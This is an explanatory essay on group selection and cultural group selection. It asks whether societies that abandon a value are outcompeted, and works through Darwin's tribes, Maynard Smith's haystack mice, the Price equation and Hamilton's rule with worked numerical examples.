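# Group selection and the survival of values: can societies that drop a value be outcompeted by those that keep it?

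## What does it mean to say that a society which drops a value will be outcompeted?

People who argue about patriotism, honesty or birth rates often predict that a society that abandons a useful value will lose out to societies that keep it. This would be a case of group selection, in which a trait becomes more common because groups that have it survive, grow or multiply more than groups that lack it. Charles Darwin used the idea to explain human morality. In the 1960s biologists largely rejected it for animals, arguing that selfish individuals spread inside unselfish groups faster than groups replace one another. Researchers who study human culture have since revived the idea as cultural group selection, in which learned norms or institutions spread because the groups that have them outdo other groups.

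Suppose two farming societies live on opposite banks of a river. Each has about a thousand adults, and everyone fit enough has a duty to turn out when raiders come, so either bank can muster 300 people. Then parents on the south bank stop teaching the duty, though nobody repeals it, and young people come to find it quaint. After two generations, only 80 people there answer the alarm, while the north bank can still muster 300. The north bank are the keepers of the value and the south bank are the droppers. The claim that the droppers will be outcompeted means that the keepers will eventually replace them, and that the duty to defend will therefore survive on the river even though half the people there gave it up.

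### Some terms from biology

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over generations. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to have. In biology, an animal behaves altruistically when it raises the fitness of others and lowers its own, whatever its intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which call out when they see a predator. The call warns the other monkeys but draws the predator's attention to the caller.

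A monkey that keeps quiet benefits from everyone else's calls and takes none of the risk. It is a free rider, meaning it enjoys what the group provides without helping to provide it. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives the human examples of dodging taxes and staying out of the fighting. The encyclopedia entry uses illustrative numbers to explain the problem. Two altruists who pair up have 11 offspring each, and two selfish partners have 5 each. When an altruist pairs with a selfish partner, the selfish one has 20 and the altruist has none. A pair of altruists therefore does better than a selfish pair, but an animal has more offspring by being selfish whichever partner it gets (20 against 11 with an altruist, 5 against 0 with a selfish partner). The biologists David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson summarized this in a rule of thumb, quoted in Scientific American's *Individual versus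 Group in Natural Selection*: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups."

On the north bank, the free rider is the man who hears the alarm and stays in bed. His house is as safe as anyone's, and he avoids the risk of being speared by a raider. If his neighbours fine or shun him so harshly that he is worse off staying in bed than fighting, then fighting is no longer altruism in the biologist's sense, because it benefits the individual as well as the group.

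Migration can also erode a difference between two societies. People marry across the river or move for land. If the newcomers do not take up local ways, the two banks grow more alike, and competition between them has less difference to act on.

### What exactly the south bank dropped

People who make this claim often use "value" to mean a norm, an institution or a practice as well. A value here is something people care about for its own sake and judge conduct by, such as the safety of their neighbours. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) defines the other three. A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group shares and whose breach provokes moral disapproval. An institution is an arrangement, from gossip and taboos to courts and police, that structures people's dealings and changes what they lose by cooperating or shirking. A practice is what people do. In the river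 example, the norm is that everyone turns out, the institution might be a muster roll with a fine for absence, and the practice is 300 people standing on the bank with spears.

In some societies, people's behaviour differs from the values they profess. Smith describes the Mukogodo, who live among richer Maa-speaking neighbours in Kenya. Their stated norm is to prefer sons, yet parents invest more in daughters, because poor sons compete badly for wives. They probably borrowed the norm from those higher-status neighbours. Tibetan pastoralists show the same mismatch. Smith argues that behaviour drives evolution, whatever people profess.

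In the river example, the south bank could lose all feeling for the duty and still pay mercenaries to defend the bank, so dropping the value would not weaken it militarily, at least while the money lasts. It could also go on praising the duty at every festival and send only 80 people. Anyone who argues that a society will suffer for dropping a value has to explain which practice goes with the value and why nothing else could do the same job.

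### The claim in six steps

Spelled out, the argument that droppers lose to keepers has six premises.

1. Societies differ in whether they hold the value. If both banks dropped the duty together, there would be no keepers left to win.
2. The difference lasts, in spite of free riders, migrants and fashion. North-bankers go on turning out although each of them would be safer in bed and their cousins across the water laugh at them.
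3. The value yields more weapons, wealth or people. Three hundred defenders against 80 is an advantage in a fight. But people who are drilling are not ploughing, so what counts is the balance.
4. That advantage displaces rivals or makes them imitate. A stronger neighbour who is content to stay at home displaces nobody.
5. The value travels with the winner. The people who take over the south bank still honour the duty, and so do their grandchildren.
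6. All this happens faster than societies lose the value from inside. If the takeover needs six generations and the duty decays in three, the north bank will have dropped it before it wins.

In conversation, people tend to argue for step 3 and assume the rest. Step 4 is fairly safe as a general statement about history. Smith, who is sceptical about much of the theory, says there is irrefutable evidence that larger and better organised groups with better technology have displaced smaller ones, citing the replacement of hunting and gathering by farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the rise of nation states. That evidence covers organisation and technology, but does not show which of the winners' values, if any, helped them win.

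Step 5 can fail even when a society wins the war because of the value. Suppose the north bank conquers the south with its 300 spears, collects tribute, and spends it on hired guards. The north bank's children never have to answer an alarm, and two generations later the value is gone.

### Darwin's tribes

Charles Darwin first set out the idea in *The Descent of Man*. He imagined two tribes in the same country, equal except that one had more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members, who were always ready to warn and defend each other. This tribe, he wrote, "would succeed better and conquer the other." He thought trust would give it the advantage, because disciplined soldiers beat undisciplined hordes chiefly through each man's confidence in his comrades. A tribe with still more such members would later conquer the winners, and so moral qualities would slowly spread through the world.

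Darwin seems to have wavered over how firmly to state this claim. In the first edition of *The Descent of Man*, from 1871, the sentence about self-sacrificing tribes begins "There can be no doubt". The second edition, from 1874, omits those words, but it also changes the description of morality from "one element" in a tribe's success to "one important element".

Darwin recognized the free-rider problem. The bravest men, who fought at the front in war, would on average die in larger numbers than others and leave fewer children, so he thought natural selection within a tribe was unlikely to make such men more common. By contrast, he argued, if one man devises a new snare or weapon, the others copy him out of self-interest and they all profit, but they don't have the same motive to copy a man who dies for them.

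Darwin answered this difficulty in two ways. People learn that those who help others tend to get help back, and, much more powerfully, he thought, they crave praise and dread blame. A man who sacrificed himself for glory might rouse the same wish in others, and so do his tribe far more good than by fathering children with his character. This influence works through example and learning. But Darwin, writing before genes were understood, also supposed that habits kept up over many generations become hereditary, which biologists no longer accept. His tribes therefore differ partly by birth and partly by upbringing, and he did not need to decide how much of each. Anyone who uses his argument today does need to decide, because the objections to group selection apply differently to inherited and learned traits.

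Darwin was also not very confident about extending the argument to modern states. He wrote that highly civilised nations "do not supplant and exterminate one another as do savage tribes", and he put their progress down mainly to education, law, custom and public opinion. (The chapter ranks peoples from savage to civilised and treats the displacement of the former by the latter as mostly progress, but the argument does not depend on that ranking.) Several writers had objected that if natural selection were real, a people as gifted as the ancient Greeks should have kept rising and populated the whole of Europe. Darwin answered that a people can have great advantages and still perish for lack of something else. The Greeks, he suggested, may have declined because their small states never held together, because of slavery, or because of "extreme sensuality". He added that Western Europeans owed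 little to descent from the Greeks and much to their writings. On his account, the Greeks lost the contest but their ideas spread anyway, which is the reverse of step 5.

### Ways of losing

"Outcompeted" covers several quite different fates, and what happens to the value depends on which of them the droppers meet.

In the most direct case, the society that kept the value kills the people of the society that dropped it, or drives them out. Families from the north bank, who kept the value, then farm the south bank and bring all their beliefs with them.

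More often, perhaps, the keepers conquer the droppers and absorb them. According to *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, a defeated group may cease to exist as a unit while its survivors quickly join the winners, either passively, through marriage and migration, or under coercion. Darwin noticed that victorious tribes grow by absorbing others, and cited the legal historian Henry Maine's observation that the absorbed come in time to believe they share the victors' ancestors. But absorption need not be a complete victory for the winners' culture. If a thousand north-bankers take in 900 south-bankers, nearly half the adults in the enlarged society grew up without the duty, and the keepers have taken in more droppers than free riding at home would have produced for a long time.

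A society that keeps the value can outgrow one that drops it without any fighting. Suppose the villages on the north bank of a river keep the value and are safer as a result. They lose fewer children, and after some generations they have 5,000 people while the south bank, which dropped the value, still has 1,000. The southerners have been outcompeted only in the sense that they are now a sixth of the river's population, and they may be content and still live without the value.

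A society that drops a value can also lose its people to one that keeps it. People on the south bank who are tired of raids move across the river, and the south bank empties. The society they join grows, but they chose it for its safety and may not help guard the riverbank themselves.

Finally, the people of the south bank may see that the north sleeps soundly and revive the duty themselves. The value then spreads without anyone dying or moving. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* lists this kind of copying by neighbours as one of three types of group selection, alongside faster growth and direct conflict such as war. But the south bank might copy only the muster roll and the spears, and not the sense of duty.

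### The mirror image

The same reasoning also implies that if a value reduces a society's power, the societies that keep it should lose to those that drop it. The American writer Andrew Schmookler made this the theme of his 1984 book *The Parable of the Tribes*. He describes a group of tribes within reach of one another, all of which choose peace except one. The aggressor destroys one neighbour and subjugates and absorbs another. A third flees to a poor, inaccessible place. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by becoming more like the aggressor. In all four cases, the ways of power spread. Schmookler writes that "no one is free to choose peace", because a single tribe can force all the others to arm.

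In this story the value under threat is restraint, and the societies that drop it win. In another extract he posted online, Schmookler (2013) writes that the warlike may also eliminate the pacifistic, the ambitious may eliminate the content, and those willing to exploit nature may eliminate those who revere it. He argued that selection for power was an extremely important force in history but not the only one, since antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them.

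So competition between societies favours keeping a value only when step 3 does, and whether it does can depend on the circumstances. For example, a scruple against lying may help a society attract trading partners but cause it to lose a war.

The opposite case, in which a society wins by dropping a value, is easy to confuse with free riding. Free riding happens inside a society, where individuals who shirk do better than neighbours who do not. In Schmookler's parable, a whole society drops its restraint towards outsiders and beats the societies that keep theirs. It must still persuade its own members to risk their lives, which presumably takes courage and loyalty to one another, the virtues that Darwin praised. The conquering tribe therefore has the same difficulty as the north bank in keeping those virtues.

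### Reassurance and warning

People use the claim both to comfort and to frighten, and Darwin did both in one chapter. He concluded that because tribes have always supplanted other tribes, the standard of morality would "everywhere tend to rise and increase". Some pages later, borrowing from W. R. Greg and from Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, he warned that a nation whose reckless members outbreed its prudent ones will "retrograde", as had happened too often before.

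People still make this argument. *Cultural Network Structure*, a post in the economist Robin Hanson's newsletter *Overcoming Bias*, attributes norms such as democracy, gender equality, due process and the rules of just war mostly to the cultural evolution of groups, and rejects the idea that group selection never happens. Someone who accepts this can conclude that present norms have survived a long contest and deserve some trust, and that tampering with them is dangerous.

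The warning that the south bank will lose requires only steps 1 to 4, because the south bank will still have been conquered even if the north bank's grandchildren later forget the duty. Reassuring someone who cares about the duty itself, and not about either bank, also requires steps 5 and 6. A long record of weak societies falling to strong ones therefore supports the warning much better than it supports the reassurance.

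Even if all six steps hold, the values that survive are the ones that yield power, and they may or may not be worth having. Schmookler thought the process was indifferent to human welfare, not hostile to it. He cautioned readers in rich, free countries against taking their good fortune as a sign that history favours the good. Their comfort, he argued, might be a by-product of whatever currently produces power, like the comfort of a dairy cow whose owner feeds her well until she is worth more as meat.

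## Why did biologists reject group selection?

Darwin worried that the bravest men in a tribe would die young and leave few children. For much of the twentieth century, most biologists who wrote about animal behaviour did not share this worry. In *The strategic revolution*, an essay for the fortieth anniversary of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner recalls that they readily explained any behaviour by its benefit to the species. On this view, parents fed their young and stags settled quarrels by locking antlers so that the species would continue. Gardner thinks these explanations held the science back because anyone could offer one without investigating further.

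### Birds that hold back

In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards turned this habit of thought into an explicit theory in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*. He had found that many kinds of animals, mainly birds, seemed to breed less than they could, and he argued that they were restraining themselves for the good of the group. In his view, a population that breeds without limit strips its food supply and crashes, while one whose members hold back survives, so restrained populations should come to outnumber the others. This argument has the same form as the claim about the river, with breeding restraint in place of the duty to fight.

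Wynne-Edwards thought that selection between groups easily outweighed selection within them, according to the biologist David Sloan Wilson in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. Wilson has defended group selection since the 1970s, so his series of posts is an advocate's history, but even he thinks Wynne-Edwards claimed far too much. Histories of Ecology's *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* (2012) points out that Wynne-Edwards offered no mechanism to stop cheats from undermining the benefit to the group.

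The ornithologist David Lack had already found a simpler explanation of the birds' behaviour. He showed that laying more eggs does not always produce more surviving chicks, because the parents cannot feed them all. In a lean year, a pair that lays six eggs might raise two chicks while a pair that lays four raises three. The smaller clutch looks like restraint for the good of the flock, but it leaves the parents with more descendants. John Maynard Smith, a leading British evolutionary biologist, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he, Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain had discussed Wynne-Edwards's ideas at length in Oxford and agreed that they were interesting but false.

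### Subversion from within

Lack's explanation covers birds that gain by laying fewer eggs, but not a bird that gives up descendants for the sake of the flock. The American biologist George Williams argued at length against the idea of such sacrifice in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. According to ProSocial World's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, he pointed out that selection depends on relative fitness, so an animal's genes spread if it leaves more offspring than its neighbours, however well or badly the whole group is doing.

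Suppose a flock of 1,000 birds all lay fewer eggs than they could raise, and food is plentiful as a result. Then one bird hatches with a mutation that makes it lay a full clutch, or such a bird flies in from another flock. It eats the food the others have spared and raises 10% more young than they do. Its descendants inherit the habit and the 10% advantage. The unrestrained birds make up half the flock after about 73 generations and 99% after about 121. A restrained bird never does better than an unrestrained one in the same flock, even though every bird ends up hungrier. Biologists call this spread of free riders inside a cooperative group, until it is no longer cooperative, subversion from within.

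For restraint to survive, flocks would have to die out and be replaced by restrained ones faster than free riders take over within flocks. This condition is hard to meet because a flock can die only once, while the hundreds of births and deaths within it each year all give selection a chance to act. Williams argued that selection works only when differences in success are large enough compared with chance and the rate of random change. He thought competing versions of a gene within a population met this condition but groups did not. He also proposed that biologists should attribute an adaptation to no higher level than the evidence requires.

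Dawkins gave the popular version of the argument in *The Selfish Gene* in 1976. He wrote that a group of altruists may be less likely to die out than a selfish one, but that a single selfish rebel, born there or arriving from a neighbouring group, is enough to undo it. Wilson replies on ProSocial World that this fairly describes the two opposing forces but does not prove that one is stronger.

Simulations suggest that group selection can preserve altruism only under narrow conditions. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, describes a simulation in which altruism reduces an individual's fitness by only 3%, and groups of pure altruists do twice as well as groups of pure egoists. Each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replace one in five of the members that die. Altruists and egoists coexist under these conditions,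 but egoists take over if the groups have 50 members or if altruism reduces fitness by 6%. If it reduces fitness by more than about 10%, altruists can survive only in groups of around five. Yudkowsky concludes that the process is mathematically possible but very difficult, and he doubts that foxes, for example, live in groups that would allow it.

### Mice in haystacks

The most influential calculation came two years before Williams's book, in John Maynard Smith's *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), a letter to *Nature* replying to Wynne-Edwards. Maynard Smith imagined a species of mouse that lives only in haystacks. One fertilised female founds each colony, so it starts with four copies of any given gene, two of hers and two from her mate. Her descendants breed in the haystack for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate at random across the whole population, and start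 again in new haystacks.

In Maynard Smith's haystack model, one version of a gene makes mice docile and another makes them aggressive. Aggressive mice outbreed docile ones in the same haystack, but a haystack with only docile mice produces more mice in total. Maynard Smith assumed that if even one of a haystack's four founding genes is aggressive, no docile genes are left there by the time the mice leave.

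Suppose half of the mice that found 100 haystacks are docile and the other half are aggressive. Every founder is purebred, because each haystack ends up with only docile genes or only aggressive genes. With random mating, 25 haystacks start with two docile parents, 25 with two aggressive parents and 50 with one of each. At the end, 20 mice leave each docile haystack and 10 leave each aggressive one.

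- The 25 docile haystacks produce 500 docile mice.
- The 50 mixed haystacks have turned aggressive, and produce 500 aggressive mice.
- The 25 haystacks that were aggressive from the start produce 250 more.

Docile mice are now 500 out of 1,250, or 40%. Their share falls to 28% after the next round, then 14%, then 4%. Docility disappears even though an all-docile haystack produces twice as many mice as any other, because so many docile mice end up in mixed haystacks, where they leave no docile descendants.

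In general, if a share *p* of the founders are docile, then *p*² of the haystacks are purely docile. If those haystacks produce *k* times as many mice as the rest, the docile share in the next round is *kp*² / (*kp*² + 1 − *p*²). The docile share grows only if *k* is greater than 1 + 1/*p*. Purely docile haystacks must therefore produce more than three times as many mice as the others when half the mice are docile, more than 11 times as many when 10% are, and more than 101 times as many when 1% are. Even when almost every mouse is docile, they must produce more than twice as many.

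The mathematician Peter Taylor and David Sloan Wilson summarise the 1964 result the same way in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks* (1988). They report that selection could favour the altruists only if they had a two-fold advantage and were already common. A new trait starts out rare, so it could not spread unless nearly all females mated inside their own haystack before leaving. Docile sisters would then mate with docile brothers, and docile haystacks would give rise to more docile haystacks however rare they were.

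### How long the mice stay

In Maynard Smith's model, the aggressive gene always eliminates the docile gene from mixed haystacks before the mice leave. The result can change if the mice leave sooner. In a modified version with the same 100 haystacks, the ratio of aggressive to docile genes in a mixed haystack starts at one to one and doubles each generation. The number of mice leaving a mixed haystack rises from 10 to 20 in proportion to its remaining docile share. The docile share of the whole population starts at 50%, and how it changes depends on when the mice leave.

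| Generations in the haystack | Docile share left in mixed haystacks | Docile share of all mice that leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 51% |
| 2 | 20% | 46% |
| 3 | 11% | 43% |
| Enough to remove every docile gene | 0% | 40% |

If the mice leave after one generation, docility becomes slightly more common. Docile genes lose out to aggressive ones in the mixed haystacks, but the extra mice from the docile haystacks more than make up for the loss. If the mice stay for two generations or more, docility becomes less common.

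In the 1980s Wilson dropped the assumption that selfish genes completely take over every mixed haystack. He instead gave altruism a cost *c* to the altruist and a benefit *b* to the animal it helps. In his example on ProSocial World, a haystack starts with one altruistic and three selfish genes. Over ten generations the altruistic share might fall from 25% to 8%, while the haystack might still produce 40% more than an entirely selfish one. On those figures alone, a rare altruistic gene would still lose. If 100 genes leave the selfish haystack, each of its four founding genes has left 25 copies, while the one altruistic founder in the mixed haystack has left about 11 of the 140 genes that leave it. But Wilson reports that with other reasonable costs and benefits altruism does spread, even when it starts out rare.

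Taylor and Wilson found that a longer stay can also help the altruists. In a small haystack, chance alone tends to make one of the four founding genes take over. If free riders have only a slight advantage, this happens before selection removes the altruists, so some haystacks become entirely altruistic and others entirely selfish. Altruism then spreads if the benefit *b* times *R* is greater than the cost *c*, where *R* measures how closely related the members of a haystack are. In haystacks that stay at 20 mice, *R* rises from 0.50 after one generation to 0.66 after ten and 0.96 after eighty, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost after one generation but only slightly greater than the cost after eighty. If free riders have a large advantage, selection removes the altruists long before chance can help them. In haystacks that keep growing, *R* never gets much above one half.

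Taylor and Wilson add another condition, that a group's advantage has to produce extra emigrants. If every haystack fills up to the same size whatever its members do, the same number of mice leave each one, and altruism could spread only in a completely inbred group.

Wilson thinks Maynard Smith's model was biased against group selection because it assumed the worst possible outcome for the docile gene, that it would vanish from any mixed haystack. Gregory Pollock complained in 1989 that, under this assumption, group selection could work only if groups with a single cheat died out as fast as new cheats arose, which is nearly absurd. But Histories of Ecology points out that Maynard Smith also included conditions he believed group selection needed. His groups were isolated for a time, each had only a few founders, and a group that ran out of food could not immediately invade its neighbours'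 supply.

Maynard Smith preferred an idea from William Hamilton, then a graduate student, that altruism can evolve when it benefits relatives likely to carry the same gene. He named it kin selection in his letter. Mice in a haystack are relatives too, since they all descend from one pair. Hamilton himself came to regard kin selection as a kind of group selection in 1975, after George Price had published an equation that separates change within groups from change between them. By then most of the field had already rejected group selection. In 1982 Dawkins compared further work on it to the search for a perpetual motion machine.

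### Genes, bodies and groups

Many biologists also rejected group selection for a reason that concerns what natural selection acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) distinguishes four questions that people often confuse in this debate, and much of the disagreement between Dawkins and Wilson comes from treating two of them as one.

Williams observed that a sexually reproducing animal's combination of genes is unique and will never occur again, however well the animal survives. But a gene passes from parent to child as a nearly exact copy and can last for thousands of generations. Selection can add up over time only if it acts on something that persists. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book, Williams therefore described selection as a competition among individuals "and ultimately among the genes". In this gene-centred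 view, bodies and groups are the means by which genes get copied.

Dawkins called the two roles the replicator, which gets copied, and the vehicle, which carries replicators and interacts with the world. A bird is a vehicle for its genes, which are replicators. They spread or disappear depending on how well the bird finds food, escapes hawks and raises chicks.

Even if only genes are replicators, selection could still act on groups. Birds are not replicators either, so an argument that ruled out selection between flocks on those grounds would also rule out selection between birds, and nobody believes that. Whether birds compete as individuals or as flocks, some genes become more common as a result. Wilson makes this point on ProSocial World, arguing that if altruism evolves because altruistic groups do better, the gene for altruism must have become more common. A gene-centred account therefore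 describes the result of any contest, including one that altruistic groups win, but cannot predict which side will win.

### Wilson's charge and Dawkins's answer

Wilson calls the mistake naive gene selectionism, the unquestioning belief that selection operates on genes and that this counts against group selection. He puts it alongside naive group selectionism, the older belief that adaptations for the good of the group arise without special conditions. As an example of naive gene selectionism, he cites the biologist Richard Alexander, who wrote in 1979 that Williams had shown that selection is hardly ever effective on anything except genetic replicators. In Wilson's reading, Williams rejected group selection because he judged selection within groups to be stronger than selection between groups, not because genes are replicators.

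Dawkins says he never made the mistake. When Wilson and E. O. Wilson wrote in *New Scientist* in 2007 that he had eventually acknowledged it, he called the statement a barefaced lie and dismissed the redefinition of group selection as semantic double talk. In a longer reply, which Wilson quotes on ProSocial World, Dawkins said that in 1982 he had only been distinguishing claims about vehicles from claims about replicators. He agreed that group selection models treat groups as vehicles, but still thought they were "invalid vehicle models".

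In arguing against groups as vehicles, Dawkins compares the genes in a body to a rowing crew. No rower can win unless the whole crew does, so each does best by pulling with the others. Members of a flock are not bound together like this, because one bird can prosper while the flock declines. Wilson answers that group selection does not require such a close bond. The mice in a haystack compete with each other constantly, but altruism can still spread among them if the haystacks differ enough.

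Wilson seems right that showing groups are not replicators doesn't refute models of group selection, if those models treat groups as vehicles. This more or less follows from Dawkins's distinction between replicators and vehicles. The remaining dispute is about how often real groups differ enough, and last long enough, for their differences to outweigh competition inside them, which is the question Maynard Smith's mouse model was meant to answer.

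Gardner calls the group selectionism of the early 1960s pseudoscience, but he does not accept Dawkins's reasons for treating the gene as the real competitor. Genes may last longer than bodies, he argues, but whole organisms are what we see striving and showing adaptive design. He also notes that Dawkins treats the choice between the gene's viewpoint and the individual's as philosophical, since both lead to the same predictions. Gardner remains one of the harshest critics of Wilson's approach, yet ProSocial World quotes him as saying, "Everyone agrees that group selection occurs."

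### What this means for the six steps

Subversion from within threatens step 2 (the difference lasts) and step 6 (the keepers win before the value decays) of the argument about droppers and keepers. In the river example, the north-banker who stays in bed is like the bird that lays a full clutch.

The speed of this process in birds does not carry over to people. The figure of 73 generations rests on the assumption that free riders spread by having more young, who inherit the habit at birth. Whatever their father does, a man's sons may learn a duty from their uncles or pick up shirking from their friends in a single summer. Learned habits can therefore decay or recover much faster than inherited ones, so it would be a mistake to apply the haystack model's pessimism or arithmetic directly to them.

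Maynard Smith's conditions do suggest what to look for. The two banks of the river are not well isolated, because they trade and intermarry. The condition about founders could hold if, say, twenty north-bank families who all honour the duty set up a new village upstream. Whether a society can keep its neighbours from taking its advantage depends on the value. Hungrier neighbours can seize the full granary of a people who farm sparingly to preserve their soil, while a people who turn out to fight can defend what their duty has gained them. So courage has a better chance than thrift, at least while the neighbours are raiders.

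An experiment with insects raises a problem for step 3, the step that people argue for most confidently. About a decade after the controversy, Michael Wade imposed selection between groups in the laboratory, which rarely happens in nature. As Yudkowsky recounts, he repeatedly bred from the insect populations with the fewest adults. Wynne-Edwards's theory suggests that the insects would evolve to breed less. Instead, they evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Selection between groups had worked, but it favored small populations, and cannibalism was one way to keep them small. Competition between societies would likewise favor whatever helps a society win wars or store food, and the value that people had in mind may be only one way of doing that.

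The argument about replicators is a much weaker objection. It could count against the claim only by showing that selection cannot act on groups, and it does not show that. It does raise the question of whether values are passed on accurately enough for selection to build on, which matters for step 5. But the philosopher Elliott Sober, whose 1984 argument Wilson repeats on ProSocial World, gives a reason to think that exact copying is unnecessary. Wing length in a laboratory population of fruit flies keeps the same bell-shaped distribution for generations, although no two flies have the same genes. If an experimenter breeds only from the long-winged flies, the whole distribution shifts, and it would do so whatever the mechanism of inheritance, as long as offspring resembled their parents. Similarly, north-bankers need not all understand their duty in the same way for it to become more or less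 common along the river, as long as their children are more like their parents in this respect than like the children across the river.

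## When can competition between groups outweigh competition within them?

Maynard Smith used his haystack model to answer this question for one imaginary species of mouse. In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that applies to any population made up of groups. Researchers now use it to study learned habits as well as genes.

In a simple example of the equation, two villages on a river have 100 people each. The duty to turn out against raiders is kept by 80 people in the upstream village and 20 in the downstream village, and the rest have dropped it. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10, meaning ten descendants in the next generation, which is unrealistic for people but keeps the fractions simple. Keeping the duty lowers a person's fitness by 1. Each person who keeps it also produces a benefit of 5, which is shared equally among everyone in the village, including those who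 have dropped the duty. So each person upstream gains 5 × 0.8 = 4, and each person downstream gains 5 × 0.2 = 1.

| | Upstream | Downstream | Both villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Fitness of a keeper | 13 | 10 | |
| Fitness of a dropper | 14 | 11 | |
| Keepers in the next generation | 1,040 of 1,320 | 200 of 1,080 | 1,240 of 2,400 |
| Keepers' new share | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

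Droppers leave more descendants than keepers in both villages, so the keepers' share falls in each. But their share of the combined population rises, because the village with more keepers grows faster. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. The outcome depends on how much the duty benefits the village. If each keeper brings the village 2 instead of 5, the upstream village grows only a little faster than the downstream one, and the keepers' overall share falls to 49.3%.

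### The Price equation and F_ST

Price's equation splits the change into the two forces at work in the example:

average fitness × change in the keepers' share = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance between groups is positive here because the village with more keepers has higher average fitness. The covariance within groups is negative because a keeper has lower fitness than a dropper in the same village.

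Beheim and Bell (2024) use this equation in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* to work out when altruism spreads, and give the derivation in their supplementary materials. Let *c* be what a person loses by keeping the duty, *b* what the group gains from each person who keeps it, and *x* the share of a group's members who keep it. Variance measures how much people differ. Call the variance between groups *B*, the average variance within groups *W*, and the total *T* = *B* + *W*.

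1. A dropper's fitness is the baseline plus *bx*. A keeper's is the baseline plus *bx* minus *c*.
2. A group's average fitness is therefore the baseline plus (*b* − *c*)*x*, which makes the covariance between groups (*b* − *c*)*B*.
3. Everyone in a group receives the same *bx*, so only the cost separates keepers from droppers there. The covariance within groups is −*cW*.
4. The sum is (*b* − *c*)*B* − *cW*, which simplifies to *bB* − *cT*.
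5. This is positive when *B*/*T* is greater than *c*/*b*.

The ratio *B*/*T* is F_ST, the share of variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 when all groups are alike and 1 when each group is uniform and the groups differ. So a trait that harms its bearer by *c* and benefits its group by *b* spreads when F_ST > *c*/*b*.

In the two villages, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each village is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which leaves 0.09 between them, so F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Keepers gain if the benefit is 5, because the threshold is then 1/5 = 0.2, but lose if the benefit is 2, because the threshold rises to 1/2 = 0.5. The condition doesn't depend on the keepers' overall share, so a rare duty can spread under the same condition as a common one, whereas docility in Maynard Smith's mice had to be common already.

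After one generation the villages differ in size, so the split stays exact only if the larger village counts for more in the averages. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which uses the equation to analyse simulated rules for harvesting and monitoring a shared resource, weights its groups by size for this reason. The derivation above also assumes that children always take after their parents. The full equation includes a transmission term because they may not. If just over 3% of the keepers' children dropped the duty, and no droppers' children took it up, the gain from 50% to 51.7% would disappear.

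### Hamilton's rule

William Hamilton's theory of kin selection rests on a very similar condition, which also appeared in Taylor and Wilson's haystacks. Hamilton's rule, from 1964, is that altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is again the cost to the helper, *b* is now the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness. Smith defines *r* as the extent to which those who interact share the trait beyond its average frequency in the population. For genes, this mostly comes from common ancestry, so *r* is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a sibling can have five more therefore meets the condition, since 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 is greater than 1, but it would not if it did the same for a first cousin, since 0.125 × 5 = 0.625.

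In the two villages, four in five keepers live upstream, so the average keeper lives in a village where 68% of people keep the duty, and the average dropper lives in one where 32% do. The difference, 0.36, is the value of both *r* and F_ST here. The average keeper therefore gains 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 more descendants than the average dropper, loses 1 by keeping the duty, and ends up 0.8 ahead, with 12.4 descendants against 11.6.

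These people don't need to be related, as long as the keepers live mostly among other keepers. The rule can therefore apply to learned values, and two strangers from the same village can have a high *r* for a duty they both learned there.

### Weak and strong altruism

In a village of 100, a person who keeps the duty gives up 1 and brings the village 5, of which his own share is 0.05, so he ends up 0.95 worse off. Biologists call this strong altruism, because he does worse than his free-riding neighbours and also worse than he would have done as a free rider himself.

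In a hamlet of four people, with the numbers otherwise the same, a lone keeper gets back 5/4 = 1.25 times what he contributes, so he is 0.25 better off than if he had contributed nothing. His three neighbours do better still, because each of them gets 1.25 and contributes nothing. This is weak altruism, in which the altruist gains in absolute terms but gains less than the others in his group.

The difference matters because weak altruism can spread even when groups form at random, as Smith explains, while strong altruism needs altruists to end up together more often than by chance. The F_ST condition gives the same answer. When people form groups of *n* at random, F_ST is about 1/*n*. That is 0.25 in hamlets of four, above the threshold of 0.2, but only 0.01 in villages of 100, far below it.

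Kin selection researchers do not count weak altruism as altruism, because it raises the altruist's own fitness. Multilevel selection researchers, who separate selection within groups from selection between them, do count it. The two camps can therefore agree on all the numbers in an example and still disagree about whether anyone behaved altruistically.

### Two theories or one?

Hamilton's rule and Price's equation predict the same change in the two villages, and many biologists conclude that kin selection and multilevel selection are two ways of counting the same births. According to David Sloan Wilson's *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), Hamilton changed his mind about group selection because he saw from Price's equation that selfishness beats altruism within families too, and that altruism spreads among relatives only because families with more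 altruists leave more offspring.

Wilson complains that some researchers still commit what he and Elliott Sober named the averaging fallacy. They average a trait's fitness over all groups, find that it is higher than the alternative's, and conclude that individual selection favoured the trait. In the two villages, this would mean noting that keepers average 12.4 descendants and droppers 11.6, and calling the duty self-interested, even though no keeper has more descendants than a dropper in the same village.

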